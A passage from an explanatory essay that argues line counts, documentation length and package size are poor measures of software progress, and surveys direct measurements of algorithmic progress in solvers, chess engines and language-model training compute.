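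The speaker was probably Russell Standish, EcoLab's developer, who knew the software well but was hardly impartial. *Announcing Ecolab4 project* (Standish, 2000) presented the new version along with a technique for describing C++ objects automatically. C++ programs of the time couldn't easily inspect their own objects while running, so a programmer who wanted a script to read or change a model's variables had to write a small function for each one. This work led to Classdesc, a tool that creates these functions automatically.

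Standish and Leow's *EcoLab* describes a system in which the user writes a model as a C++ class and adds a single macro call, after which a script can set the model's variables and run it. The user also gets commands to save a simulation and restart it later without writing more code. Changing one line of the script turns a list of printed numbers into a continuously updated plot.

Some of this saving arises because the count excludes the functions that Classdesc generates, as well as the scripting language and plotting tools, which come from the outside libraries TCL, Tk and BLT. But the programmer no longer has to write or maintain that code, so the lower count is right as a measure of human work. It doesn't mean that the simulations got faster. The speaker claimed that the software had more functions, and a script that controls a model doesn't reduce the arithmetic inside it.

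The Viewpoints Research Institute in California, whose best-known member was the personal computing pioneer Alan Kay, tried the same thing on a much larger scale. In *STEPS Toward The Reinvention Of Programming*, Kay complains of an "inverse Moore's Law", much like Lanier's, in which most things seem to require millions or hundreds of millions of lines. Starting in the late 2000s, the institute tried to recreate personal computing in 20,000 lines, including everything from the documents on the screen down to the hardware. The US National Science Foundation and a private donor funded the work.

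Amelang, Freudenberg and colleagues (2011) describe in *STEPS Toward Expressive Programming Systems* how they would take one area, such as graphics, and look for mathematical relations that covered everything it had to do. They then designed a small programming language in which they could write those relations almost directly, and used it to build that part of the system. Their graphics language, Nile, let them write all the drawing the system needed, including fonts, shadows and transparency, in 457 lines, which they considered at least 100 times smaller than other graphics systems. They also reworked the central formula, which cut it from about 80 lines to 45.

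By 2011 they had a working system, called Frank, that people could use to edit documents, give presentations and handle email. They wrote their whole progress report in it. They had planned to leave code that only made the system faster out of the line count, but they needed so little of it that they included it, and the total was still under 20,000 lines.

However, the comparison with hundreds of millions of lines is very loose. Amelang and colleagues acknowledge that comparing code counts fairly across systems is "difficult to impossible". Frank still depended on outside software, which they called scaffolding, and they said they could make only relative judgments until they removed it. They hadn't yet installed their compact networking code properly or eliminated most of the conventional operating system. They also built a simpler alternative to the existing web instead of supporting it,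 which avoided a huge amount of compatibility code. By 2013, a later version of the document editor, with its framework and the compiler for its language, took about 10,000 lines, half the original budget for the whole system.

A commercial system would also have to run on thousands of kinds of hardware, resist attackers, work in dozens of languages and open files from twenty years ago. The code needed to do all this would probably undo much of the claimed thousandfold reduction. Even a tenfold reduction would be remarkable, but in a line count it would look like the loss of 90% of the software.

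Like EcoLab, Frank provides little evidence about algorithmic progress. Amelang and colleagues report that one of their graphics tests ran nearly 30 times faster on a machine with 40 processor cores, because Nile divides work among cores automatically. That speedup is relative to Nile itself on less hardware. To establish algorithmic progress, they would have to show that Nile draws the same picture with less computation than another graphics system.

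### Code that gave way to learned weights

Neural networks make line counts even harder to interpret, because developers can replace code with numbers that a computer learns from data. The most quoted example is Google Translate, whose code supposedly fell from 500,000 lines to 500 when Google switched to a neural network in 2016. The figures seem to come from 2017 remarks by Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research group. They are suspiciously round, and it's unclear what the 500 lines include. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), which describes the new system, gives no line count for either version.

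When people compared translations of simple, isolated sentences, the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than the old one. So the code probably got much shorter as the product improved, though the factor of 1,000 is unreliable.

The old system also learned from existing translations, rather than following hand-written rules. It stored phrases with their likely equivalents, and needed a lot of code to split up sentences, choose phrases and put the results in order. The neural network learned to do these steps together. Its 500 lines, if that figure is right, would describe the network using TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. They would leave out TensorFlow itself, the code that prepares the data and serves millions of users, the learned weights and the training data. Google trained one English–French test version on 36 million pairs of sentences, using 96 graphics processors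 for about six days.

The chess program Stockfish is easier to check because its code is public. It searches through possible moves and uses an evaluation function to score the positions they lead to. For years, its developers wrote this function by hand, with rules for things like exposed kings and weak pawns. In 2020, Stockfish 12 added a small neural network that scored most positions instead. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in version 16.1, released in February 2024. According to their release notes, that version gained up to 27 points over version 16 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another.

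The network had brought a much bigger improvement in 2020, when the developers were adding code, and by 2024 the old rules contributed very little, so those points should not be credited to the deletion. The program got stronger both while its code grew and while it shrank.

The smaller count also omits the network's learned weights and the code for training it. The first layer of the 2020 network connected 41,024 inputs to 256 units, which takes 41,024 × 256, or about 10.5 million, weights. These are in a separate data file, and the training code is in a separate repository. Stockfish's developers trained the early networks on scores that Stockfish had calculated with its hand-written evaluation, so some of the chess knowledge in the deleted lines had already passed into the weights.

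Counting a neural network's weights as lines of code doesn't fix the line count. A developer can double the number of weights by changing one number in a program, and a larger network isn't always better. Weights also differ from library code because nobody wrote them, and a programmer can't read them to see which rule the network applies.

### Why other size measures agree

Defenders of line counts can reasonably answer some of these objections by saying that if the measures agree, an analyst may as well use the one that is easiest to compute. Hofmann and colleagues chose source lines because Herraiz and colleagues had found that they correlated highly with many other measures of size and complexity, such as the number of functions. *Research trends in structural software complexity* (Mens, 2016) reports similar results from as early as 1981. It also describes a study in which simple counts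 of lines and branches did better than a more elaborate measure at identifying code that was likely to change or contain faults.

Some of those measures come from Maurice Halstead, who in the 1970s treated a program as a sequence of operators, such as + and =, and operands, such as variables and numbers. Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of different operators and operands, and N₁ and N₂ the total numbers of times they appear. Then

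volume V = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(n₁ + n₂)

difficulty D = (n₁ × N₂) / (2n₂)

effort E = D × V

The statement x = x + 1 has two different operators (= and +) and two different operands (x and 1), with x appearing twice. Its volume is 5 × log₂ 4 = 10, its difficulty is (2 × 3)/4 = 1.5 and its effort is 15. If a programmer writes the statement ten times in a row, the numbers of different operators and operands stay the same but the totals rise tenfold, so the volume becomes 100, the difficulty 15 and the effort 1,500.

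The program has grown by all of these measures and by line count, yet the single statement x = x + 10 gives the same result with a volume of 10 and an effort of 15. The measures agree, and are all wrong, because they all respond to the amount of text. Alpernas and colleagues also conclude from the correlations that other size measures share the problems of line counts.

Function points, which Allan Albrecht introduced in 1979, are a more serious alternative because they are meant to measure what a program does for its users. An analyst counts features such as inputs, outputs, user interactions, files and connections to other programs. Writing x = x + 1 ten times doesn't change any of these, and neither does choosing the 15-line KWIC program over the 3-line one.

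Counting function points properly takes work, so researchers often calculate them from line counts instead. Calleja and colleagues did this to correct for differences between programming languages in malware, and then found, as they expected, a clear correlation between function points and lines. They also estimated programming effort with a formula based on line counts, and effort grew by the same 11% a year as lines did. Because function points and effort were both calculated from line counts, their agreement with line counts provides no independent support.

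Even properly counted function points miss most algorithmic progress. A sorting program has the same inputs and outputs whether it uses insertion sort or merge sort. Google Translate takes a text and returns a translation, as it did before 2016, so a 60% drop in its errors would leave its function points unchanged. Mens distinguishes the complexity a developer faces from the time and memory an algorithm uses, and the correlations among size measures concern only the former. To find out whether size tracks capability, researchers would have to compare it with something they measured by running the program, such as its speed on a fixed task or the quality of its answers.

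## Are documentation length and package size better measures?

A count of documented functions is probably a better guide to what software can do than a line count, but it is no better as a measure of algorithmic progress. Package size is worse than either for most purposes.

### The case for counting documentation

Gershenson suggested on the FRIAM mailing list that manuals might work where line counts fail. This makes sense because a manual describes what a program does for its users and mostly leaves out how it does it. The 3-line and 15-line versions of KWIC need the same manual, as would a C version several times as long. Reformatting code, copying it or rewriting it in another language changes the line count but adds nothing to the manual.

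Page counts are a poor measure because a wordy writer fills more pages. Counting documented items avoids most of this problem. This works well for the operating system Unix because its developers have kept a manual in much the same form since the early 1970s, with separate sections for items such as user commands, system calls and library functions. Spinellis (2018), in *Documented unix facilities over 48 years*, traced 15,596 different documented items through 93 versions of the system. He typed in some early manuals from scans, corrected machine-read text for others, and extracted the rest automatically from archived source code.

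The figure of 15,596 includes everything that ever appeared in the manual, even items developers later removed. It therefore isn't the size of any one version and doesn't give a growth rate, which requires sizes at two dates. Unix began in 1970 with a kernel of about 2,500 lines and 26 commands, according to the *Unix History Repository*, and by 2018 it was a system of 30 million lines. FreeBSD 11, a descendant from 2016, has roughly a thousand user commands. The number of commands therefore grew about fortyfold, or 8% a year, while the code grew 12,000-fold, or 22% a year.

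The 12,000 figure is too high because it compares a kernel with a complete system. But even a tenth of it would mean that code grew thirty times as much as the number of commands. Some of the difference is waste of the kinds described in the previous section, and some is real function that the count leaves out, since a command counts once whether it has two options or fifty.

The count also depends on which section of the manual is used. By the latest versions in Spinellis's data, Unix had roughly 8,000 documented C library functions but only about 400 system calls, and Israeli and Feitelson proposed the number of system calls as a measure of functionality. Counts also include items that add nothing, such as a second command that does the same job as the first. *The Evolution of the Unix System Architecture* (2021) reports that Unix has accumulated duplicated functions and facilities that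 nobody uses, while architectural innovation has slowed.

The C++ standard, the official definition of the programming language, provides another long series. Omissions are less of a problem there because compiler writers rely on the text to decide what a correct program does. ISO, which publishes the standard, lists 732 pages for the first edition, in 1998, and 1,853 for the 2020 edition in its catalogue. That is growth of 4.3% a year, which doubles the length about every 16 years. This is about a fifth of the median rate that Hatton and colleagues found for code, but a committee has to agree on every addition to the standard, which is not typical of software development.

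### Habits, interfaces and generated text

The FRIAM participant who disliked Gershenson's idea pointed out that some programmers hate writing documentation. This distorts a growth rate only if the undocumented share changes, as it has for Unix kernels. The Unix manual's section on the kernel's internal interfaces has no entries in Spinellis's data until the mid-1990s, and about 2,000 by FreeBSD 11. Kernels had internal functions all along, but developers only began describing them in the manual then. If developers document 60% of a program's functions at the start of a decade and 90% at the end, the number of documented functions rises by half even if they add no functions. That is growth of 4% a year, as fast as the C++ standard grew.

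A clearer interface can shorten the documentation because it needs less explanation. For example, once Classdesc generated the functions that connect EcoLab models to scripts, users no longer had to learn to write them, so the software became easier to use and its instructions became shorter. Counting documented functions instead of pages helps only a little, since a designer who merges five confusing commands into one good one also lowers that count.

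A documentation generator typically reads the source code and automatically produces an entry for each function, with its name, its inputs and any comment the programmer left. This documentation grows with the code, so its length has the same problems as line counts. If a programmer splits one long function into five short ones, the generator produces five entries instead of one, even though the program does the same thing as before.

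These problems are manageable when people write a manual by hand to a stable convention, as they do for most of Unix. An analyst can leave out the sections where the convention changed and check a sample of entries for duplicates. For software in general, documentation practices differ too much for the counts to be comparable.

### A faster program with the same manual

Suppose the entire manual for KWIC is the sentence "Prints every rotation of every line, in alphabetical order." If the programmer switches from insertion sort to merge sort, the wait for a million rotations falls from 42 minutes to a fifth of a second, as in the earlier sorting example. The manual is still correct and complete, so it doesn't need to change.

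Documentation length was used as a measure because a manual describes what software does. The manual doesn't describe how much computation the software needs, so it stays the same when a better algorithm reduces that amount. No improvement in how people write or count documentation would fix this.

Some specifications are exceptions because they also limit how much computation a function may use. The 1998 C++ standard required sorting n items to take about n log n comparisons on average, which allowed methods that do far worse on unlucky inputs. A footnote referred readers who cared about the worst case to other functions. The 2011 edition required the n log n bound for every input. For a list of a million items, this could reduce the worst case from hundreds of billions of comparisons to tens of millions. The committee strengthened the guarantee by deleting the words "on the average" and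 the footnote, which made the standard slightly shorter.

### Four meanings of package size

Package size seems to meet some of the objections to line counts. It includes the images, data and learned weights that come with a program, and sometimes the libraries too. Package managers, the programs that install software, also record it automatically. But "size" can refer to at least four quantities: the number of packages, the size of the unpacked source, the installed size, and the download size.

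Most of the long series come from Debian, a free operating system that volunteers have built since 1993. Its maintainers turn other developers' programs into source packages, which hold the code and any changes Debian has made. They then compile each source package into one or more binary packages for users to install. The text editor Emacs 19, for example, had one source package but two binary packages, one for the editor and one for its add-on modules.

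Common packaging decisions affect the four quantities differently:

| Change | Number of packages | Unpacked source | Installed size | Download size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split one binary package into three | Up by two | Same | Same, or smaller for users who skip a part | Same, or smaller for users who skip a part |
| Bundle a copy of a library | Same | Up | Up | Up |
| Add high-resolution images | Same | Up | Up | Up |
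| Compress the download better | Same | Same | Same | Down |

Bundling can greatly increase total package size. If a thousand programs each come with their own copy of a 2 MB library, the copies take up 2 GB, while a single shared copy takes up 2 MB. Rousseau and colleagues cite a study of more than 4 million public projects on the hosting site GitHub, in which almost 70% of the code consisted of exact copies of files.

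Compression is a rare case in which a better algorithm affects package size. A better method packs the same files into fewer bytes, so the download shrinks, which would look like a decline to anyone who takes larger size as a sign of progress.

A package's size in bytes can also be a poor measure of how much code it contains. According to Debian, the source of phpunit-lines-of-code, a tool for counting lines of code, takes up 29,772 kB but has only 510 source lines. The source of sysstat, a set of tools for monitoring a computer's performance, is smaller, at 21,156 kB, but has about 54,000 source lines, or about 150 times as many per byte.

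### Two decades of Debian

In *Debsources*, Caneill and Zacchiroli (2014) loaded nearly every Debian release into one database and measured each with the same tools. The growth rates in the last row are calculated from their counts.

| Release | Source packages | Source lines | Files | Unpacked source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 2.0, July 1998 | 1,373 | 35 million | 0.35 million | 4.1 GB |
| Debian 3.0, July 2002 | 5,583 | 143 million | 1.4 million | 18.2 GB |
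| Debian 4.0, April 2007 | 10,550 | 282 million | 2.9 million | 45.0 GB |
| Debian 7, May 2013 | 17,570 | 609 million | 6.6 million | 125.8 GB |
| CAGR, 1998–2013 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.26 |

Over fifteen years the number of packages grew 13-fold and the number of bytes 31-fold, though their growth rates look similar. The growth rate of 1.21 for lines equals the median that Hatton and colleagues reported for single programs, probably by coincidence, since Debian grows mostly by adding programs. The average package had about 26,000 source lines in 1998 and 27,000 in 2007, then grew to 35,000 by 2013.

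The earlier study *Macro-level software evolution* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues, 2009) found that Debian doubled in size every two years and had about 300 million lines in 2007. In Caneill and Zacchiroli's data, that pace held only at first. The line count roughly doubled from 1998 to 2000 and again by 2002, but the next doubling took almost five years. Caneill and Zacchiroli describe the growth as linear up to 2007 and faster than linear after that.

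Villegas, Muñoz and Bonachela (2020), in *Evolution in the Debian GNU/Linux software network*, plot the number of packages in Debian's first 14 releases against release number. They find exponential growth, at one rate before the eighth release and another after it. But Debian's first releases were about six months apart, whereas version 3.1 (the eighth, counting from version 1.1) took almost three years. The same percentage growth per release is therefore much slower growth per year when releases are further apart.

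Debian has grown more slowly since 2013. Debian (2025) gives 1,463,291,186 lines of code and 403 GB for Debian 13, which came out in August 2025. *How big is Debian?* (2023) also put the total at over a billion lines, ten times the 2002 figure. If the counting rules stayed the same, lines grew by 7% a year from 2013 to 2025, and bytes by 10%. The rate for lines may be too low, since the tool that Caneill and Zacchiroli used ignored JavaScript, and Debian may still use that tool.

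The size of the source in bytes has grown faster than the number of source lines. Unpacked source averaged about 117 bytes per source line in 1998, 207 in 2013 and 276 in 2025. Programmers rarely write lines longer than 80 characters, so most of those bytes must be something other than code, such as comments, documentation, test data and images. A growth rate based on bytes increasingly measures this other material.

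The number of packages has different faults. The fourfold difference between Debian 7's 17,570 packages and Debian 13's 69,830 is misleading, because the first figure counts source packages and the second counts binary packages. Among source packages, *Uncovering and Mitigating the Impact of Frozen Package Versions for Fixed-Release Linux* (2024) reports that the number of projects slightly more than doubled between Debian 7 and Debian 11. Rousseau and colleagues point out that the number also depends on how much work Debian's volunteers can take on. Caneill and Zacchiroli suggest that maintainers may be dividing software into packages to control complexity, much as programmers refactor code.

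Each package counts as one, whatever its size. In Debian 7, the Linux kernel and the web browser Chromium each had more than 10 million source lines, while half of all packages had fewer than 3,900. Improving a package doesn't change the count either. Debian's developers updated 44,326 packages for version 13, about 63% of the total, and the count would be the same even if those updates had made every program a hundred times faster.

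Download size also depends on hardware. Debian's *mirror_size*, a file for people who host copies of the archive, lists 418,550 MiB for the main part of Debian 13, including source and binary packages, which is 25% more than for Debian 11. The total includes compiled versions of the same programs for seven kinds of processor, so it rises when Debian adds a kind and falls when it drops one, even if nobody writes a new program.

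### Unused code in machine-learning frameworks

Much of an installed package may also be code that its user never runs. In *The Hidden Bloat in Machine Learning Systems*, Zhang and Ali-Eldin (2025) measured this unused code in PyTorch, TensorFlow, vLLM and Transformers, four frameworks, or collections of libraries, for building and running neural networks. They ran ten jobs, including training a small image classifier and generating text with the language model Llama 2.

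While a job ran, their tool recorded which functions the job used on the main processor and which routines it started on the graphics processor (GPU). To detect the GPU routines, the tool monitored a function in Nvidia's driver that a program has to call once, by name, for each routine it starts. The tool would miss routines that other GPU routines started directly. But the compiler puts those in the same block of the file as the routines that start them, so Zhang and Ali-Eldin kept every block that contained a recorded routine. They blanked out the rest and ran the job again.

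The library files for a job took up 2.6 to 3.9 GB, and Zhang and Ali-Eldin could remove 40 to 55% of that. CPU code shrank by 46 to 72%, and GPU code by 66 to 75%. The outputs remained essentially identical, with no difference in test scores or generated text.

Most of the GPU code was unused because it was written for other types of GPU, just as most Linux drivers are for hardware that a given laptop doesn't have. Code for other types of GPU made up more than 80% of the removed blocks. One PyTorch library contained code for six GPU architectures, and a machine with one type of GPU needs the code for only one.

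However, "unused" here means unused by one job. Zhang and Ali-Eldin compared five jobs that ran on the same PyTorch library, and any two of them shared only 6 to 42% of the GPU routines that either used. A copy of PyTorch stripped down for image classification would therefore probably fail at translation. The 40 to 55% is an estimate of what one user with one job could do without, and the share that no user needs must be much smaller. *Machine learning systems are bloated and vulnerable* (2024) describes a similar problem in machine-learning containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

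Package size is only loosely related to computation. Replacing the eight largest library files with the reduced versions saved an average of 2.6 seconds per job, because the computer had less code to load into memory. The saving was 45% for an eight-second job but too small to measure for an 80-minute training run. The networks still needed the same arithmetic, so removing about half of the code brought no algorithmic progress.

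### Files of learned weights

Whether the framework or the model takes up more space depends on the model. The image classifier that Zhang and Ali-Eldin trained has 4.3 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up about 17 MB, and the PyTorch files were more than 200 times as large. The version of Llama 2 they used has 7 billion weights, which take up 14 GB at two bytes each, or about four times as much as the framework. For a large language model, package size is therefore mostly a count of weights:

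file size ≈ number of weights × bytes per weight

Developers can change documentation length or package size without improving the model. For example, storing each weight in four bits instead of sixteen cuts the file to a quarter of its size and usually makes the model only slightly worse.

Better training methods can make a smaller model outperform a larger one, so file size can fall as ability improves. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights, or 350 GB at two bytes each. In 2023 Meta released LLaMA-13B, which has 13 billion weights, or 26 GB, making it 93% smaller. Meta reported that it outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta had trained it on about three times as much text, but training took only about a quarter of the compute because the model had far fewer weights.

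Model size is still informative. If developers train several models in the same way, the larger ones usually perform better, and Meta's 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA outperformed LLaMA-13B. But size indicates ability only while the methods stay the same, and algorithmic progress changes the methods.

The table compares documentation length and package size with line counts.

| Measure | What it counts | What inflates it | What shrinks it | Would a faster algorithm register? |
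|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line count | Lines of source text | Copied and generated code, support for old hardware | Refactoring, outside libraries, replacing code with learned weights | Only through the few lines that change, and the count may go up or down |
| Documentation length | Pages, words or documented functions | Generated text, duplicated functions, more thorough documentation | Undocumented features, clearer interfaces | No, unless the manual states how much computation a function needs |
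| Package size | Number of packages, or bytes of code, data and weights | Split packages, bundled libraries, images, code for other hardware, more weights | Merged packages, shared libraries, compression, fewer or less precise weights | Barely, though better compression or training methods can make the file smaller |

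## How is algorithmic progress measured directly?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress directly by fixing a task and a level of performance, then recording how much computation each generation of methods needs to reach it. They run the old and new programs on the same machine, or count arithmetic operations, so that faster chips don't affect the result. The compute-efficiency gain is the ratio of the old amount of computation to the new. If a program from 2010 takes 600 seconds and one from 2020 takes 20 seconds on the same computer, the gain is 30-fold, or about 40% a year.

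The gain measured this way usually depends on the size of the task. In the earlier sorting example, the gain is about 25 for a thousand items, about 12,500 for a million, and about 8 million for a billion.

### Classical problems

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) collected records of progress in logic problems, chess and Go, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. In chess, Go and physics simulation, hardware seemed to explain about half the progress. Some optimization programs had roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware.

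Grace warned that these estimates were probably optimistic, since people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. She trusted competitions more than surveys written after the fact. The competitions she examined showed much slower progress, 5 to 15% a year, in programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding out whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true.

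In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) reduced this selection problem by including every computational problem discussed in any of 57 textbooks. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, whose improvements they traced through 1,137 research papers. They calculated each gain from the formula for how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, as in the sorting example, without running any programs.

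| Input size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Families varied widely around the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. In 1971, for example, researchers cut the work of building an optimal binary search tree, a structure for looking things up quickly, from exponential in the number of items to roughly proportional to that number.

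The yearly rates also make progress look steady when it wasn't. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm, so most of the progress came in one or two jumps, with decades of no improvement in between.

Formulas of this kind ignore constant factors, which can matter in practice. Sherry and Thompson mention a 1990 method for multiplying matrices that, as far as they know, nobody has implemented because its constants are so large. They checked the 65% of families for which they could reconstruct the number of steps, and found that including the constants hardly changed the results. More seriously, their method misses any improvement that makes a program ten times faster at every input size. It also leaves out approximate methods, which people often use when an exact answer takes too long.

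Studies of commercial optimization software do capture such improvements. In linear programming, a computer finds the best plan that satisfies a set of constraints, such as the cheapest way to supply shops from several warehouses. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks, which makes the problem much harder.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compares solvers from both ends of that period on the same modern PC, using the fastest old solver and the fastest new one for each problem. The rates below are calculated from the paper's average speedup factors over 19 years.

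| Source of improvement | Factor, 2001–2020 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for linear programming | about 9 | 12% |
| Algorithms for mixed-integer programming | about 50 | 23% |
| Hardware | about 20 | 17% |

Running an old solver on both a Pentium III and the modern PC gives the hardware factor. The solver was 21 times faster on average on the modern PC, but the ratio ranged from 16 to nearly 47 depending on the problem. A second test also gave a factor of about 20, which fell by half when other programs kept the machine busy. Old programs can't use several processor cores without a redesign, which is one reason the yearly speedup is well below the 40 to 50% that Larus reported for processors.

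The algorithmic factors vary even more. Hardware and software improvements together made one mixed-integer problem run 33 times faster and another 13,700 times faster. For the second, the new solver examined 915 branches of possible solutions instead of 687,056.

The averages also leave out the most important gains. One standard collection includes 149 problems that none of the old solvers could finish within 24 hours, so those problems have no speedup to average. Koch and colleagues point out that an analyst could produce any factor by including more such problems and allowing more time. They believe that their factors considerably understate algorithmic progress, although they acknowledge that developers tune new solvers on the standard collections, which raises the factors.

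This freedom probably explains much of the disagreement among published figures. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a machine-independent speedup of 780,000 times between 1991 and 2015, or 76% a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a similar total. But an earlier study described by Koch and colleagues compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of one solver and found an average speedup of only 68 times. The old version failed to solve 85% of the problems within the time limit, and a time limit caps the measurable gain. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined gain from algorithms and hardware since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. Koch and colleagues' factor of 1,000 for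 mixed-integer programming is at the bottom of that range.

### Old software on new computers

Splitting progress between hardware and software is also difficult because each can make the other more useful. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested three old and three new SAT solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems the best solver in each group solved.

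| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

New software on the old computer solved 106 problems, while old software on the new computer solved 93. Fichte and colleagues reasonably conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware. But no single share of the total gain of 122 problems can be credited to software, because the answer depends on which upgrade is counted first. If software comes first, it accounts for 33 problems, or 27% of the gain. If hardware comes first, software accounts for the remaining 102, or 84%. New solvers benefit much more than old ones from a fast computer with plenty of memory, so most of the gain requires both new software and new hardware.

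A new chess engine's gain in compute efficiency may reflect better software or merely software better suited to bigger computers. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed two experiments to tell these apart. The first runs the old engine on its original hardware and measures how little computation the new engine needs to match it. The second runs the new engine on modern hardware and measures how much more computation the old engine needs to catch up.

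hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran a version of this with Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, and Stockfish 13. Together with ratings for the 2016 engine Stockfish 8 from his earlier post *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, his data give three very different answers:

- **At the strength Rebel had on a 1994 PC**, the gain is about 6. By hippke's estimate, Rebel examined about 90,000 positions per move there and had an Elo rating of 2415. Stockfish 8 reaches that rating with roughly 16,000 positions.
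- **At the strength Rebel has on a modern PC**, the gain is 800. Rebel needed 16 million positions per move to equal Stockfish 13 with 20,000.
- **At the strength Stockfish 13 has on a modern PC**, the gain is probably at least tens of millions. Rebel was 941 points behind at equal computation. It had gained only 274 points from 200 times as much computation, or 36 per doubling, so it would need about 26 more doublings. Even that is optimistic, because the benefit of each doubling shrinks.

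Only the figure of 800 comes from a direct match. The figure of 6 combines ratings from different lists and depends on a rough estimate of Rebel's speed in 1994. Even if that estimate is ten times too low, the gain on old hardware would be about 60, still far below 800.

Hippke also divided the rating gain between hardware and software. Hardware accounted for 274 of the 1,215 points between Rebel on a 1994 PC and Stockfish 13 on a 2020 PC, or 23%. This split favors software because it measures the hardware gain on Rebel, the older program. Stockfish 8 gained roughly 430 points from the same increase in computation. Between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13, which are eight years apart, the split was about half and half, close to what Grace had found.

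The figures for Stockfish 13 omit the computation used to train its neural network. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge learned in training, or at least measure its effect, because ignoring the computation needed to learn it would exaggerate what programmers had achieved.

### Estimates for language models

For AI models, researchers usually compare training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a model. The simplest comparisons work like those for solvers. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 72% a year (cited in Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025).

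To combine better methods with bigger budgets, forecasters use effective compute:

effective compute = compute-efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁴ FLOP and another two years later with 10²⁵ FLOP. If methods improved threefold a year, they improved ninefold over the two years, so the second model's effective compute is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in terms of the older methods. This is 90 times the first model's, although the developer used only ten times as many operations. If methods improved tenfold a year, the second model's effective compute would be 1,000 times the first's.

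For some time, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was about 3× a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). In February 2026, its first author, Anson Ho, gave a rough best guess of about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, in a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI. He was speaking for himself, not the institute. He also listed 2025 estimates by Scher, by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and by a group that included himself. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) reported a much lower figure from experiments with small models.

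| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | Pretraining |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 | Mostly pretraining |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 | 2 to 50 | Mostly pretraining |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | Mostly pretraining |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Not stated | Pretraining, without better data |
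| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | All training |
| Patel and Han, 2026 | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | Pretraining of small models |

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into a useful assistant or teaches it to reason through problems. The ranges aren't directly comparable because some are 95% intervals, others are narrower, and Patel and Han's range covers only the noise in their own experiments.

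The uncertainty in Ho's best guess compounds over time. After three years, a twofold gain each year makes methods 8 times as efficient, while a 50-fold gain each year makes them 125,000 times as efficient.

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure directly, partly because developers often don't disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can use them to follow a long trend. Some analysts choose a level of ability and plot how the compute needed to reach it falls over time, often with only a handful of models. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

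Others fit a statistical model that relates ability to compute and time. One of Ho's own papers did this and assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given moment. This assumption is clearly false, and Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting it could make estimated growth up to nine times slower.

It is also unclear which models' compute to count. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability and needed 3% of its training compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's compute, so this looks like a more than 30-fold gain in efficiency. But the developer couldn't have made the small model without the large one, which also took compute to train.

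Still, Ho's case for a severalfold gain each year is fairly strong, at least for tasks that benchmarks measure. Different methods and concrete examples support it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did substantially better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho calculates that this corresponds to a 2- to 5-fold gain each year.

### Data and scale

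Ho himself finds it hard to explain a tenfold yearly gain by better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models aren't that different in design. He thinks better data explain much of the gain. Beren Millidge makes a similar argument in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* and objects to calling everything that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress".

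For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using different combinations of recipe and text, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data gave a gain of 12.0, while six years of better recipes gave 3.7.

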